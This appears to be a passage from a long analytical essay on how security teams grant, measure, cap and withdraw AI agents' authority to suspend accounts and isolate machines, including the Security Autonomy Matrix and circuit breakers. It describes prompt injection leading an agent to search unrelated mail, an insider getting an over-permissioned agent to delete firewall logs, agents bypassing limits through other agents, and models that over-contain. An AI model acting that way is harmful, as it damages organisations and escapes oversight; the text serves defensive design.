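At the detection stage, a rule raises the alert. Every later stage depends on this one, though few people would object to software doing it alone. In April 2025, Microsoft invalidated some sign-in tokens that it had logged by mistake, which accidentally generated alerts that users' credentials might have leaked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how its author lost access until a password reset cleared the block. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports lockouts at various organisations.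 Months of checking the quality of these alerts would not have warned a team, because the fault came from a change at Microsoft.

A team can let the agent handle **enrichment** early, because looking up the accountant's travel plans or usual devices changes nothing. The agent must also identify the type of account, because that determines the decision class. If it mistakes an administrator for an ordinary employee, it will apply the wrong grant.

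In **correlation**, the agent looks for related activity, such as a new inbox rule that hides replies, or sign-ins to colleagues' accounts from the same address. If that address belongs to the firm's own remote-access service, one false link between sign-ins could lead the agent to recommend disabling a whole department's accounts.

The recommendation stage involves two judgements: whether an intruder has the account, and what to do about it. Microsoft sells an agent that makes the first judgement for identity alerts (Microsoft, 2026). Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, a July 2026 product announcement, describes an agent that makes both and then acts. Blackpoint, which sells security monitoring to IT service providers, says it ran the model alongside its analysts until the model's recommendations consistently matched their judgement.

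That resembles Hawkins's probation, but the announcement doesn't report how often the agent agreed with analysts or how many legitimate users it has suspended. A model that matches analysts' decisions may also reproduce their mistakes. Blackpoint keeps retraining its model on its analysts' decisions, so the version now suspending accounts differs from the one that passed the trial.

**Action.** Blackpoint's agent suspends the account, forces a password reset and disrupts active sessions. It escalates anything below its confidence threshold to an analyst. The company says it contains attacks in under two minutes on average and in as little as 21 seconds.

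Disabling an account may not remove the intruder immediately, though. According to Microsoft's guidance on revoking access, applications accept access tokens, which are temporary passes that last an hour by default. Some applications also keep their own sessions, which Microsoft's sign-in service can't end directly. Applications that support a newer feature can cut off a user in near real time. A team should therefore measure the time until the intruder loses access, as well as the time until the agent sends the command.

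Rollback can take several steps too. If the firm runs its own user directory, Microsoft recommends disabling the account there as well and resetting its password twice. Whoever reverses a mistake then has to restore access in both places and give the accountant a new password.

The number of targets matters as much as the command. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) covers signing out every user in an organisation and warns that this may disrupt operations. A good record of signing out single users is not enough reason to let an agent sign out everyone without approval.

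### Administrators and service accounts

An intruder with an administrator's account may be able to create new accounts or switch off defences, so waiting is far more harmful than it is with the accountant. A wrong lockout is also more harmful, so the earlier formula could give much the same threshold for acting. But disabling an administrator's account may lock out the person who would have reversed the mistake.

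Microsoft requires a more powerful role to disable an administrator's account than to disable an ordinary user's. A team can therefore enforce the boundary between these two decision classes by withholding that role from the agent. Microsoft also advises organisations to keep two or more emergency accounts in case they lose normal administrative access. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exclude Breakglass Accounts from Conditional Access Policies with PowerShell* (2023), most experienced administrators exempt these accounts from automatic access policies, which can lock everyone out if misconfigured. It makes sense to exempt them from the agent's actions too, provided that any use of an emergency account pages a person immediately.

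For administrators, a team might let the agent take a smaller step while it waits for approval. One example, from PCQuest's interview with Aaron Bugal, a field CISO at the security vendor Sophos, is blocking a user from opening new sessions while analysts investigate. This still inconveniences a legitimate administrator, but it leaves existing sessions open and is easy to reverse. It has no obvious place in Hawkins's five stages, because Hawkins treats action as a single step.

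Mistakes are harder to notice with service accounts, which programs use to sign in to other systems. The accountant will call the help desk when she can't sign in, but if a payroll program can't, the team may not find out until employees miss their pay. Resetting a service account's password can also break every program that still uses the old one.

The evidence is different for machine accounts too, since they have no holiday calendar to check and no phone to receive a code. Help Net Security describes how Exaforce's software traced suspicious activity on a machine account at a company called Invisible Technologies to a home internet address. The activity was harmless because the address belonged to a shared employee workspace. An agent allowed to disable the account based on the address alone would have caused a needless outage.

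However, exempting all service accounts would leave a gap. After intruders broke into many organisations through widely used network software, CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* singled out that software's service accounts for investigation. It is safer to start by having the agent recommend disabling a service account and page the program's owner, who knows what will stop working.

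### How long probation should last

Hawkins doesn't say how long the probation should last. According to PCQuest, Bugal considers the first 90 to 180 days especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. Reviewers check finished investigations to see whether the system classified the alerts correctly and responded appropriately. The system may already be acting during this review. Hawkins would start reviewing earlier, while the agent can only recommend actions and its mistakes don't lock anyone out.

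The number of decisions matters more than the number of days. If an agent's true error rate is $e$, the chance that it gets $n$ independent decisions in a row right is $(1-e)^n$. The table shows how many consecutive correct decisions bring that chance down to 5%, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

| Highest error rate the team accepts | Correct decisions in a row | At one a day | At one a month |
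|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 2 weeks | 14 months |
| 5% | 59 | 2 months | 5 years |
| 2% | 149 | 5 months | 12 years |

If one alert in 100 leads the agent to recommend disabling an ordinary account, the median organisation in Kohgadai's survey would see about one such case a day. Five months without a wrong recommendation would then be evidence that the agent's error rate on these cases is below 2%. Bugal's range is about right for that class of decision.

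It is far too short for rare ones. With the costs from the payroll-server example, an agent that disables the payroll program's account has to be right at least 80% of the time, and establishing that takes 14 correct decisions. At one decision a month, that takes more than a year. The table also understates how many decisions are needed, because it treats errors as independent, while Hawkins argues that an agent's errors tend to repeat.

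A managed security provider can reach these numbers much faster by pooling its customers' cases. But Hawkins wants each team to collect its own evidence, and a small organisation can't collect enough for rare decisions. A sensible compromise is to use the provider's record to choose which decision classes to try first, then review local cases for facts missing from other customers' data, such as which staff travel and which programs share an account.

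### Card fraud as a precedent

Hawkins points out that machines have made consequential decisions for years. She writes that in 2011 she built a platform at MasterCard that let fraud analysts write rules in plain language and deploy a defence against a new kind of fraud within minutes. ITPro's *IBM Impact 2012* says that building rules into new MasterCard products had previously taken weeks, months or years.

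In her example, though, people wrote the rules. A patent application on USPTO.report describes a similar arrangement, in which the bank that issued a card writes fraud rules and a payment processor applies them in real time. Both arrangements are closer to a SOAR playbook than to an agent.

Fraud scoring is a better precedent, because a model makes the judgement. Finextra describes a MasterCard service, running in several regions by 2011, that scored every authorisation request on its network in real time. Bank Systems & Technology reports that online merchants could use MasterCard's scores to decline risky payments automatically. But a fraud model only scores payments, whereas a SOC agent also decides what to look up and which action to propose.

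Visa says that financial institutions process thousands or millions of transactions a day, so a bank can measure a model's errors on a new type of fraud fairly soon. The median SOC handles far less volume and might take months to see as many suspected account thefts.

A wrongly declined payment also does limited damage. The customer may be embarrassed at the till and use another card. Wrongly disabling an employee's work account can do far more, depending on what the employee was doing that day.

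People complain quickly about false alarms in either setting, but missed attacks are harder to find. A cardholder can spot an unfamiliar payment on a statement, though perhaps weeks later. A company gets no similar statement of the emails an intruder has read, and in Mandiant's investigations intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days.

The cardholder also usually knows whether she made the payment, which gives the bank a fairly reliable label for training and testing its model. The labels aren't perfect, since some customers dispute payments they did make, and the bank may never learn whether a declined payment was fraudulent. Reliable labels are harder for a SOC to get. The accountant can confirm that she wasn't abroad, but she can't tell whether someone copied a token from her browser, so the label is an analyst's opinion, perhaps based on the agent's own summary.

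The precedent therefore supports automatic action on common, easily reversed decisions, such as suspending ordinary accounts at a large provider that sees many confirmed thefts. It gives little support for letting an agent disable a payroll program's account.

### Judging the agent by outcomes

Hawkins wants teams to judge agents by outcomes, such as lower losses or greater resilience to attack. She considers alert volume and triage speed measures of activity, which can improve while the organisation stays just as exposed.

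Sophos (2026) reports an average of 89 seconds from opening a case to a fully automated response, for cases its AI has authority to resolve. It also says that AI closes 52% of cases without human intervention. The announcement gives no error rate for either figure, and a fast response lowers the average time even if it disables the wrong account.

Her own figures have the right form but concern fraud prevention. She reports that her team at Intuit cut spam fraud in the company's QuickBooks accounting software by more than 98% in under five months, and that fraud fell 40% year over year while the customer experience improved. She gives no baseline or method for these self-reported results, and they don't show how well SOC agents contain attacks.

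Outcomes are also hard to measure in a SOC because serious incidents are rare. If an organisation has two account takeovers one year and one the next, the drop may be due to chance. For decisions to disable accounts, a team could track the share of disabled accounts that were really compromised, how long intruders kept access, how many further accounts they reached, and how long users waited for wrongly disabled accounts to be restored. These measures are better evidence of outcomes than response speed, and they accumulate faster than data on major breaches.

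Even a good outcome measure can miss attackers who change their methods. Fortune reports that the share of card payments on Mastercard's network that are fraudulent has fallen significantly, while scams in which criminals pose as someone the victim trusts have risen rapidly. An agent could likewise reduce account takeovers at a firm while criminals persuade its accountant over the phone to send them money.

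## The Security Autonomy Matrix: writing down, raising and withdrawing an agent's authority

A team that extends trust to its agents one class of decision at a time may soon have granted them dozens of separate permissions. If nobody writes these down, the team has to work out what an agent is allowed to do from product settings, playbooks and the memory of whoever configured them. In 2026 Lenny Zeltser, who created a widely used Linux toolkit for analysing malware, published a framework for recording these permissions, called the Security Autonomy Matrix. He summarises it in a post for SANS, the training company behind two of the surveys described earlier.

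The matrix is a table with one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to undo, such as isolating devices or removing phishing emails. The first column names the workflow and the event that starts it. The other five record what the SOC has decided:

- how independently the agent may take each kind of action
- who answers for what the agent does
- at which points a person approves, overrides or reverses an action
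- what harm could still happen, and which safeguard limits it
- which events reopen the decision, and when the row expires

Zeltser grades independence on a five-level scale, which he adapted from the standard for self-driving cars.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person does all the work |
| L1, advisory | The agent recommends or drafts, and a person carries out every action |
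| L2, supervised | The agent carries out each action after a person approves it |
| L3, conditional | The agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions |
| L4, independent | The agent acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards |

The step from L2 to L3 adds the most authority, because an L3 agent can act without human approval of the specific action. The 70% of Darktrace's respondents who let AI act only with approval would be at L2. These level numbers don't match those of Mohsin and colleagues, whose Level 2 lets software isolate ordinary machines by itself.

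### Five kinds of action

An agent gets a separate level for each of five action classes, because mistakes in them have different consequences.

| Action class | What it covers | Example in a SOC | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Querying data | Searching sign-in logs | Changes nothing, but may expose private data |
| Write | Changes the agent can reverse by itself in the same system | Isolating a laptop, disabling an account | Causes disruption until someone notices and reverses it |
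| Send | Messages to anyone outside the team that runs the agent | Emailing the laptop's owner | Reaches someone who can't unread it |
| Spend | Using money, credits or cloud quota | Starting an expensive analysis job | May use up the budget before anyone looks |
| Delete | Removing something, or destroying a state that only a saved copy or a rebuild can bring back | Purging an email, killing a process | May cause a permanent loss |

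*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, includes a scenario that shows why a single permission for every action is dangerous. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. If the company had granted Write at L3 and Delete at L2, the agent could have installed the patch, but a person would have seen the request to delete the logs.

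An action class is much broader than a decision class. The write class, for example, covers actions on both an accountant's laptop and the payroll server, which a team should treat differently. The matrix row narrows the grant by naming the workflow and adding limits, such as "up to five workstations after a high-confidence detection". A grant that specific is roughly what Hawkins means by a decision class.

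The hardest boundary to draw is between a write and a delete. In Zeltser's test, the team lists every change the action makes inside the system the agent is working in, and asks whether the agent could undo each one in that same system with the authority it already has. The action is a write if the agent could undo every change, and a delete otherwise. Restoring something from a backup or a quarantine store doesn't count as undoing a change, because it relies on a copy somebody arranged to keep.

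Isolating a laptop is a write by this test, because the agent can reconnect it from the same EDR product. Killing a process is a delete, because whatever the program held in memory is lost even if the computer starts it again. If the program was malware, that memory may have been the best evidence of what the intruder did. Security Boulevard's opinion piece *Agentic AI in the SOC* also warns that automated clean-up can destroy material that investigators, lawyers or insurers will want.

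Quarantining a file also counts as a delete. The agent removes the file and can restore it only from a stored copy, which the EDR product erases after a set number of days. Zeltser ignores this copy when classifying the action because safeguards can lapse. If the quarantine made every removal count as a write, the row would no longer show what the agent could destroy if someone misconfigured the quarantine. The team should record the quarantine as a safeguard, and may still treat it as a good reason to grant a higher level.

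This test measures how permanent an action is, not how much disruption it causes. Revoking a user's session would probably count as a delete, since no command restores the old session, but the user only has to sign in again. Disabling her account is a write, yet she can't work until somebody re-enables it. Security Boulevard's article suggests session revocation as one of the first actions to automate. *Rewiring Cyber for AI Speed*, from the consultancy Booz Allen, includes quarantining files among the low-risk actions that can run without approval.

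Both recommendations are consistent with Zeltser, who allows the same delete at different levels in different workflows. A team can use the class to identify what to worry about, but still has to choose the level for each workflow. For example, an agent might restart a stuck web server by itself but need approval to kill a suspicious program, so a team that picked one level for all deletes would get one of them wrong.

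The test also ignores effects outside the system. Reconnecting a laptop doesn't recover a sale its owner lost while it was offline. Granting someone a permission counts as a write because the agent can revoke it, but revoking it doesn't undo what that person did in the meantime.

When one action falls into two classes, the lower level applies. An agent that isolates a laptop and emails its owner in a single step performs both a write and a send, because the owner works outside the SOC. If Write is at L3 and Send is at L2, the whole step waits for approval. A team that wants fast isolation should make the email a separate step. Playbooks and scripts fall into the classes of the actions they perform. If the team can't predict what a script will do, a person should inspect it before each run.

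### Blast radius and reversibility

Zeltser weighs blast radius and reversibility when deciding which actions need approval. Blast radius is how much damage a wrong action could do, from disrupting one user's afternoon to disrupting the whole business. By reversibility, he means whether the team can undo the action faster than the damage spreads. If an agent wrongly disconnects a payroll server on payday and nobody notices for six hours, the action is not reversible in this sense, even though the agent could reconnect the server with one command.

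Teams can often redesign an action so that it can be undone, instead of arguing about its level. In one of Zeltser's sample rows, an agent has L3 authority to disable firewall rules that have gone unused for 90 days, but it keeps the rules so that anyone can turn them back on. An engineer later approves each permanent deletion. Similarly, the agent that removes phishing emails can move them to a recoverable quarantine instead of purging them.

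Security Boulevard's article recommends making isolations and blocks expire automatically unless someone extends them. Automatic expiry limits the harm from a mistake that nobody noticed. But it would also reconnect an infected laptop that nobody had examined yet, so the system should page someone before the time runs out.

Because of the risk of prompt injection, Zeltser would keep every costly or hard-to-reverse action at L2 or below when an agent reads untrusted content, such as incoming email. Attackers write much of what a SOC agent reads, so applying this rule strictly would leave very little for the agent to do alone. He allows an exception if the team tightens the grant's limits, for example by restricting which systems the agent can change. Any L3 grant for containment therefore depends heavily on its limits. Read access needs limits too, since planted text could lead an agent that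 can open every mailbox to search mail unrelated to the alert.

### The endpoint-isolation row

Zeltser includes a sample row for isolating devices. Its values are invented, but it shows how a grant can grow.

At the start, the agent has Read at L4 and Write at L2. When a detection fires, it can search the logs freely, but an analyst must approve each action before it isolates a machine. The incident response lead must approve isolating any server or more than five workstations. The SOC manager answers for the agent's actions, and an on-call incident response lead takes over after hours. The remaining risk is that the agent isolates a machine the business depends on. Every isolation therefore pages the on-call lead, and the help desk can release a wrongly isolated machine within minutes.

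Accurate isolations over a quarter are grounds for raising Write to L3, but the accountable person always makes that decision. After the promotion, the agent may isolate a device without approval if the detection is high-confidence and the incident involves no more than five workstations. It still needs the lead's approval to isolate a sixth workstation or any server. If an intruder gets into two laptops at night, the agent can isolate both as soon as the detection fires, and the on-call lead is paged afterward.

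If ransomware appears on eight laptops at once, the agent presumably isolates five and asks about the other three, so the grant should specify which to isolate first. The limit of five applies per incident. If a faulty detection opened 200 one-laptop incidents, the agent could isolate all 200 laptops without exceeding the limit. A limit on actions per hour, which Security Boulevard's article recommends, would prevent this.

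The same agent may also work in several workflows, with different authority in each. Suppose it is allowed to purge expired test data by itself, but needs approval before purging an employee's email. If one identity holds both sets of permissions, the agent can technically purge the email without asking. Zeltser recommends a separate identity for each workflow, with only that row's permissions, and says the agent must not choose which identity it uses. It also must not bypass a limit by asking another agent with wider permissions to act for it.

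If the team can't separate the identities, it should apply the most restrictive level in any row to each action class and correct the other rows to match. Zeltser warns that few products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. A team may therefore be unable to enforce the row it has written, and would then need a manual check or a lower level.

### Setting a threshold for acting alone

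The sample row doesn't define "high-confidence". A team can set a threshold for each decision class with the earlier formula, $D/(D+L)$, where $D$ is the harm a wrong action would cause and $L$ is the extra damage an intruder would do while the agent waited for approval. The agent should act at once when the probability of a real attack exceeds that threshold.

Suppose wrongly isolating a workstation costs $500 and waiting would cost another $20,000 if the attack is real. The threshold is 500 ÷ 20,500, or about 2.4%. If the target is instead a server that takes customers' orders, and isolating it by mistake costs $200,000, the threshold rises to 200,000 ÷ 220,000, or about 91%. These figures are invented, and a real team would have trouble estimating $L$ within a factor of ten. A tenfold error in $L$ would move the workstation's threshold only to 20% or 0.25%, but it would move the order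 server's to 99% or 50%. A rough estimate is therefore good enough for the workstation but risky for the server.

The rule still assumes that a human reviewer would have decided correctly. If reviewers approved 55% of wrong isolations, the order server's threshold would fall from 91% to about 82%.

It also assumes a particular wait for approval. During office hours an analyst might answer in a minute, which could reduce the extra damage from $20,000 to $2,000 and raise the workstation's threshold to 20%. At night, when requests wait longer, the threshold would return to 2.4%. A SOC could reasonably grant L3 for nights and weekends and keep L2 during the day, if someone is available at night to undo a mistake.

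The probability should be the share of the SOC's own past detections of this type that turned out to be real attacks. A product's confidence score may not match that share, especially on a network with unusual software.

### What a clean quarter shows

Suppose the agent makes 40 isolations in a quarter, all of them correct. That rules out only error rates above about 7% at 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for the length of probation. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 correct isolations in a row, or nearly two years at 40 a quarter.

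Whether 40 is enough depends on the threshold. The table combines the two calculations and adds a factory control server, which would cost $2 million to isolate by mistake. In each case, waiting during a real attack costs $20,000.

| Target | Cost of a wrong isolation | Act alone above | Highest acceptable error rate | Correct isolations in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | $500 | 2.4% | 97.6% | 1 |
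| Order server | $200,000 | 91% | 9% | 32 |
| Factory control server | $2 million | 99% | 1% | About 300 |

As with the accountant's laptop, the formula allows far too many wrong isolations of workstations, so a SOC should set a much stricter standard for isolating them. A record of 40 correct isolations probably meets that standard.

A clean quarter of 40 isolations would meet the order server's standard too, but only if all 40 involved similar servers, and few SOCs isolate that many servers in a quarter. A clean quarter is therefore reasonable evidence for the promotion in Zeltser's row, which covers only workstations, but poor evidence for extending the grant to servers.

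A record from L2 can also make the agent look better than it is. If the agent proposes 50 isolations and analysts refuse the ten that are wrong, the 40 carried out are all correct, although the agent was wrong 20% of the time. Once the agent acts alone, nobody will stop such mistakes. The team should count every proposal that falls within the proposed L3 limits, including the refused ones.

A shadow trial avoids some of this. *Why Autonomous Enforcement Must Earn Authority* describes systems that judge live traffic without acting on it and record what they would have done. People then review a varied sample of those decisions against a standard set in advance. A good record in one class gives the system no authority in another. The trial produces more cases than waiting for approved isolations, and analysts' choices don't determine which cases are included. But because the agent never isolates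 anything, the trial can't show whether the isolation command works or how long the help desk takes to reverse an isolation. The team has to test those separately.

### Taking authority back

After two false isolations in a quarter, the team returns the agent's Write grant to L2 or keeps it there. The rule's effect depends on how many isolations the agent makes. The chances below assume that errors are independent.

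| Isolations in the quarter | True error rate | Chance of no errors | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 35% | 26% |
| 40 | 1% | 67% | 6% |
| 40 | 5% | 13% | 60% |
| 400 | 1% | 2% | 91% |

The rule works fairly well at 40 isolations a quarter, where it usually demotes an agent with a 5% error rate but not one with a 1% error rate. In a small SOC with ten isolations a quarter, an agent with a 10% error rate is more likely to make no errors that quarter than to be demoted. At 400 isolations, a much more accurate agent would almost certainly lose its grant.

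Demoting that agent may still be reasonable, because four wrongly isolated machines cause four outages, however many correct isolations the agent made. The team may want two triggers: an error rate over a minimum number of cases to judge the agent, and an error count to keep disruption within what the team will tolerate. Both require someone to check isolations that nobody complained about. Otherwise, the team will count only the mistakes that users reported.

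An agent can also lose authority without making a mistake. Each row has an expiry date, after which every grant above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews the row. The agent keeps working, but a person has to approve each action, including reads. If a workflow handles 20 alerts a day and the agent makes ten lookups for each, an analyst would get 200 extra requests a day. At 16.3 seconds each, the time volunteers took to answer a short prompt, answering them would take almost an hour.

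Zeltser intends this friction to make people renew, reduce or retire the grant promptly. It may also lead them to renew without looking at the evidence, so he suggests tracking how many renewals have no record of the agent's performance. He also suggests tracking overdue renewals and differences between what the matrix permits and what the tools allow. It is sensible to avoid having a containment row expire on a Friday night.

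The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives a reason to put up with such reviews. In one scenario, a company checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then use the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments.

A significant change to the agent's model or version reopens the decision at once, because the agent's record comes from different software. This is sensible, but frequent changes can keep an agent from building a long enough record. If a vendor changes the model every six months, an agent that makes 40 isolations a quarter will never reach 300 on one version. Blackpoint's regular retraining might reopen the decision continually.

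Teams can run the new version on old cases and compare its proposals with the previous version's. If the two versions disagree on only three of the last 300 cases, analysts can look closely at those three. Agreement on old cases doesn't prove that the new version will handle new attacks well, but making the comparison is much better than ignoring the change or starting over.

### Decisions too rare to test

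Some decisions come up too rarely for an agent to build a track record. If a SOC considers isolating its order server twice a year, an agent would need 16 years to make 32 correct decisions. It is usually right to leave such decisions at L2 permanently, though the human approvers won't have a track record on them either, only their knowledge of the business.

If a team counted all servers as one class, most of the isolations would involve test machines and other servers whose isolation disrupts little. The team would collect evidence faster, but very little of it would be about the order server.

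It is usually better to find a smaller action. The agent could block the order server's connections to one suspicious address while it waits for permission to isolate the server. Suppose the block costs $1,000 if the alarm is false and prevents $5,000 of damage if the attack is real. The threshold is then about 17%, compared with 91% for full isolation, so the agent can act on weaker evidence. Many SOCs could also collect cases of this smaller action from other servers, because blocking one address has similar effects on most of them.

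A team can run a drill in which the agent isolates a copy of the server, and time how long the restore takes. This shows whether the command and the rollback work, but not whether the agent can tell a real attack from an engineer doing maintenance.

The paper *Earned autonomy* proposes granting machines authority only after they have earned it. It argues that relying on a vendor's accuracy claims, or approving kinds of action in advance, works for known threats but doesn't settle whether a machine may act against attacks nobody has seen before. That is a fair criticism of the sample row, whose L3 grant depends on a known type of high-confidence detection. However, no agent can have a record against an attack that hasn't happened yet. The best available evidence is how often the agent is right about unfamiliar activity in general, and it accumulates slowly.

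### Similar frameworks and official guidance

Rob Fuller, who says he has spent 25 years in offensive security, offers a simpler tool, the Standing Authority Matrix, in *The Day-Zero Normal*, his brief for security chiefs. According to Zeltser, the matrix lists actions that are small and reversible enough for software to take at machine speed, each with a named approver and a documented way to undo it. Listed actions run automatically, and everything else needs a person.

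A SOC could probably draft such a list in an afternoon. The list also suits rare decisions better, because an action qualifies by how it is designed and doesn't need a long track record. The drawback is that an action's small size and reversibility are a poor guide to how often the agent will choose it correctly. Blocking an address for an hour is harmless if it happens once, but an agent that blocks the wrong address 300 times a day is a nuisance.

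In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, published a proposal by its co-founder, Jim Reavis, for six levels of autonomy for AI agents. Reavis asked whether one system might warrant Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others. Zeltser allows for this by granting authority separately for each class of action.

*Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025), published on the CSA's site, extends a four-scope scheme from Amazon's cloud business. An agent in the second scope needs human approval for every action, while one in the third acts autonomously after a person starts the task. Endpoint isolation fits this scheme poorly because a detection, rather than a person, starts the task. An agent that can isolate up to five workstations without approval therefore falls outside the third scope, however tight its limits are. Zeltser's L3 fits this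 agent better because it depends on the agent's limits rather than on who started the task.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether the Security Autonomy Matrix reduces wrong containments or speeds up right ones. The case for it is based on its reasoning and on the older practices it borrows, such as expiry dates for exceptions to security policy. A SOC that adopts it could gather some evidence by recording false isolations for a few months beforehand.

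The national agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, fits the matrix easily and is firmer about approval than any of these frameworks. It says that agents should not take high-impact actions without prior human approval, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need it. Its examples of actions where errors have serious consequences include resetting systems and deleting critical records. It also tells organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, widen an agent's autonomy in phases, and reduce it after failures.

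The agencies also recommend two controls that the matrix leaves out. One is software that automatically restricts an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which would act much sooner than a quarterly count of false isolations. The other is requiring several agents to agree before a moderate-stakes action, and also requiring human approval before a high-stakes one. Agreement is less reliable if the agents all run on the same model, since they may all misread the same alert.

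The guidance is much more cautious than Zeltser in one respect. It says organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out most of what a SOC agent does, because even searching employees' mailboxes is sensitive. Yet the guidance also explains at length how to supervise high-impact actions, so it seems to allow for some organisations going further. It is general advice with no legal force, and it doesn't say whether isolating a laptop counts as high-impact. A SOC that lets an agent isolate five workstations without approval has to decide that for itself, and the residual-risk column is a good place to record the decision.

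## Agent-Lock: hard limits and circuit breakers outside the model

A team can use a quarterly review to withdraw an agent's authority after two wrong isolations, but the agent may have made 200 by the time of the review. Analysts seldom make that many mistakes. Hawkins, writing for Mitiga, therefore wants circuit breakers as well as reviews. She observes that an agent's mistakes are linked, unlike the few an analyst makes in a shift, which are usually independent of one another. She also thinks few teams monitor their own agents the way they monitor attackers.

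An average error rate hides this difference. Suppose 200 healthy laptops raise alerts each day and a SOC wrongly isolates 2% of them, or four a day on average. If the errors are independent, the SOC will isolate more than ten on fewer than one day in 300. If a single misreading affects either every alert or none, the SOC will have 98 quiet days out of 100 and lose all 200 laptops on each of the other two. With $n$ alerts, an error rate $e$ and a correlation $\rho$ between any two errors, the standard deviation of the daily number of errors, which measures how much it varies, is

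$$\sqrt{n\,e\,(1-e)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

For these laptops it is about 2 if errors are independent, 6.6 if the correlation is only 0.05, and 28 if errors always coincide.

Software can fail like this without AI. In *Agentic AI Security Guardrails*, Cohen cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024. Cohen heads AI at Torq, whose product has built-in limits.

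Language models may also share a tendency to contain too much. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. The models made at least one wrong containment in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, although they identified the real threat whenever they acted. GPT-5.2 contained something in every incident, on average at the fourth of 15 steps. Only 38% to 54% of the models' containments followed a lookup of trusted evidence about the target. The prompt may have encouraged action by listing every containment tool with examples, and newer models may show more restraint. Still, if a model tends to contain too much, its wrong containments will multiply across incidents.

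### Four ways to stop an agent

| Control | What it measures | Who resets it | What happens to work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cap | Actions in a recent period, such as isolations in the last hour | Nobody; the allowance returns with time | Actions under way finish, and further ones wait or go to a person |
| Cumulative budget | Total actions or targets in one incident | A person who grants more | The action that passes the limit may still finish, but later ones stop |
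| Behaviour trigger | How far the agent departs from its usual pattern | A person who has found the cause | The team decides beforehand whether to pause or finish |
| Manual stop | Nothing; a person judges | A manager or administrator | Pending actions pause, and completed ones stay in force |

The first three are circuit breakers. The manual stop isn't, strictly speaking, because it depends on someone noticing the problem.

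Triage Warden's *Guardrails Reference*, the manual for a tool that automates SOC work, gives an example of a rate cap on isolating machines: five isolations in any 60 minutes, 20 in any 24 hours and two at once. The cap is easy to understand and works without a baseline of normal activity.

A cumulative budget doesn't refill over time, so it also catches an agent that works slowly. Triage Warden's *Policies Guide* gives a sample limit of ten actions per incident. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on runaway agent costs, shows a weakness of such limits. The breaker it describes adds up an agent's spending and stops later calls, but can't reduce the cost of the call that went over the limit. For a SOC, this weakness matters most when one command isolates a whole group of machines. The budget should therefore count machines. The SOC should also cap how many targets one command can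 affect, a limit that Triage Warden's *Agentic AI Response* includes.

Stopping a response halfway can be worse than not starting it. If the budget allows only one of the two containments in the accountant's case, the agent might isolate her laptop while the intruder keeps reading her email. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents of any kind, avoids a similar problem by reserving the maximum an operation might use before it starts, then adjusting for actual use afterwards. A SOC could reserve both actions together and page someone if the budget doesn't allow both.

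A behaviour trigger needs a definition of "unusual". The trigger in *Persistent Billable State* trips if the text sent to a model grows by more than a fixed amount in one turn, or by a large multiple of its original size. The second test also requires a minimum increase, so tiny changes don't trip it. A SOC could use the same rule for isolations, with a minimum set so that a rise from one an hour to three doesn't stop the agent. Triage Warden's sample trigger uses errors instead. It sends an alert type to an analyst once there have been at least ten cases and more than half were false alarms. This is slower because someone has to check the cases first.

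Triage Warden's manual stop pauses pending actions and blocks new automated ones. Analysts can still act, and read-only lookups continue. Someone then has to reconnect the laptops the agent already isolated, so the team needs a list of them.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI in network operations, lists three options for an agent after an automatic breaker trips: stop, ask a person or undo what it has done. Undoing everything could reconnect infected laptops, so asking a person is usually the best choice.

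### What a cap costs

With a limit of five isolations an hour, a faulty rule that flags 200 healthy laptops can take only five offline in the first hour. If ransomware has infected 200 laptops, the same limit leaves 195 of them still not isolated after the first hour. The agent would isolate the last one after 39 hours, or after just over nine days if Triage Warden's daily limit of 20 also applied. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which circuit breakers keep a system available but sacrifice task completion.

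At the earlier invented costs of $500 per wrong isolation and $20,000 per infected laptop whose isolation is delayed, the cap saves $97,500 when the rule is faulty and costs $3.9 million when the outbreak is real. A cap that simply stopped the agent would be worth having only if fewer than about one burst in 40 were real.

However, 200 isolations at once may do far more harm than 200 separate ones. If they closed the business for a day and cost it $2 million, the cap would be worth having even if about a third of bursts were real.

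A SOC can shorten the delay caused by the cap by paging an analyst who can approve all the remaining isolations at once. Checking 195 requests at five minutes each would take about 16 hours. The analyst could instead examine two or three of the five laptops already isolated. If they are healthy and have nothing in common except the detection rule, the rule is probably faulty. If they contain the same ransomware, the analyst can approve the other 195 in one decision, and the delay might be ten minutes.

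The right cap depends on the SOC's normal workload. In a SOC that performs 40 isolations a quarter, a sixth isolation within an hour would almost always mean an outbreak or a fault, so a cap of five an hour would rarely interfere with routine work. A large managed provider would need a higher overall cap, and probably a separate one for each customer.

The count also has to cover every incident and every agent that can isolate machines. But with a single shared limit, a faulty detection rule could use up the hour's isolations just before a real intrusion. A separate limit for each rule, with a higher overall limit, would reduce that risk.

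### Why instructions aren't enough

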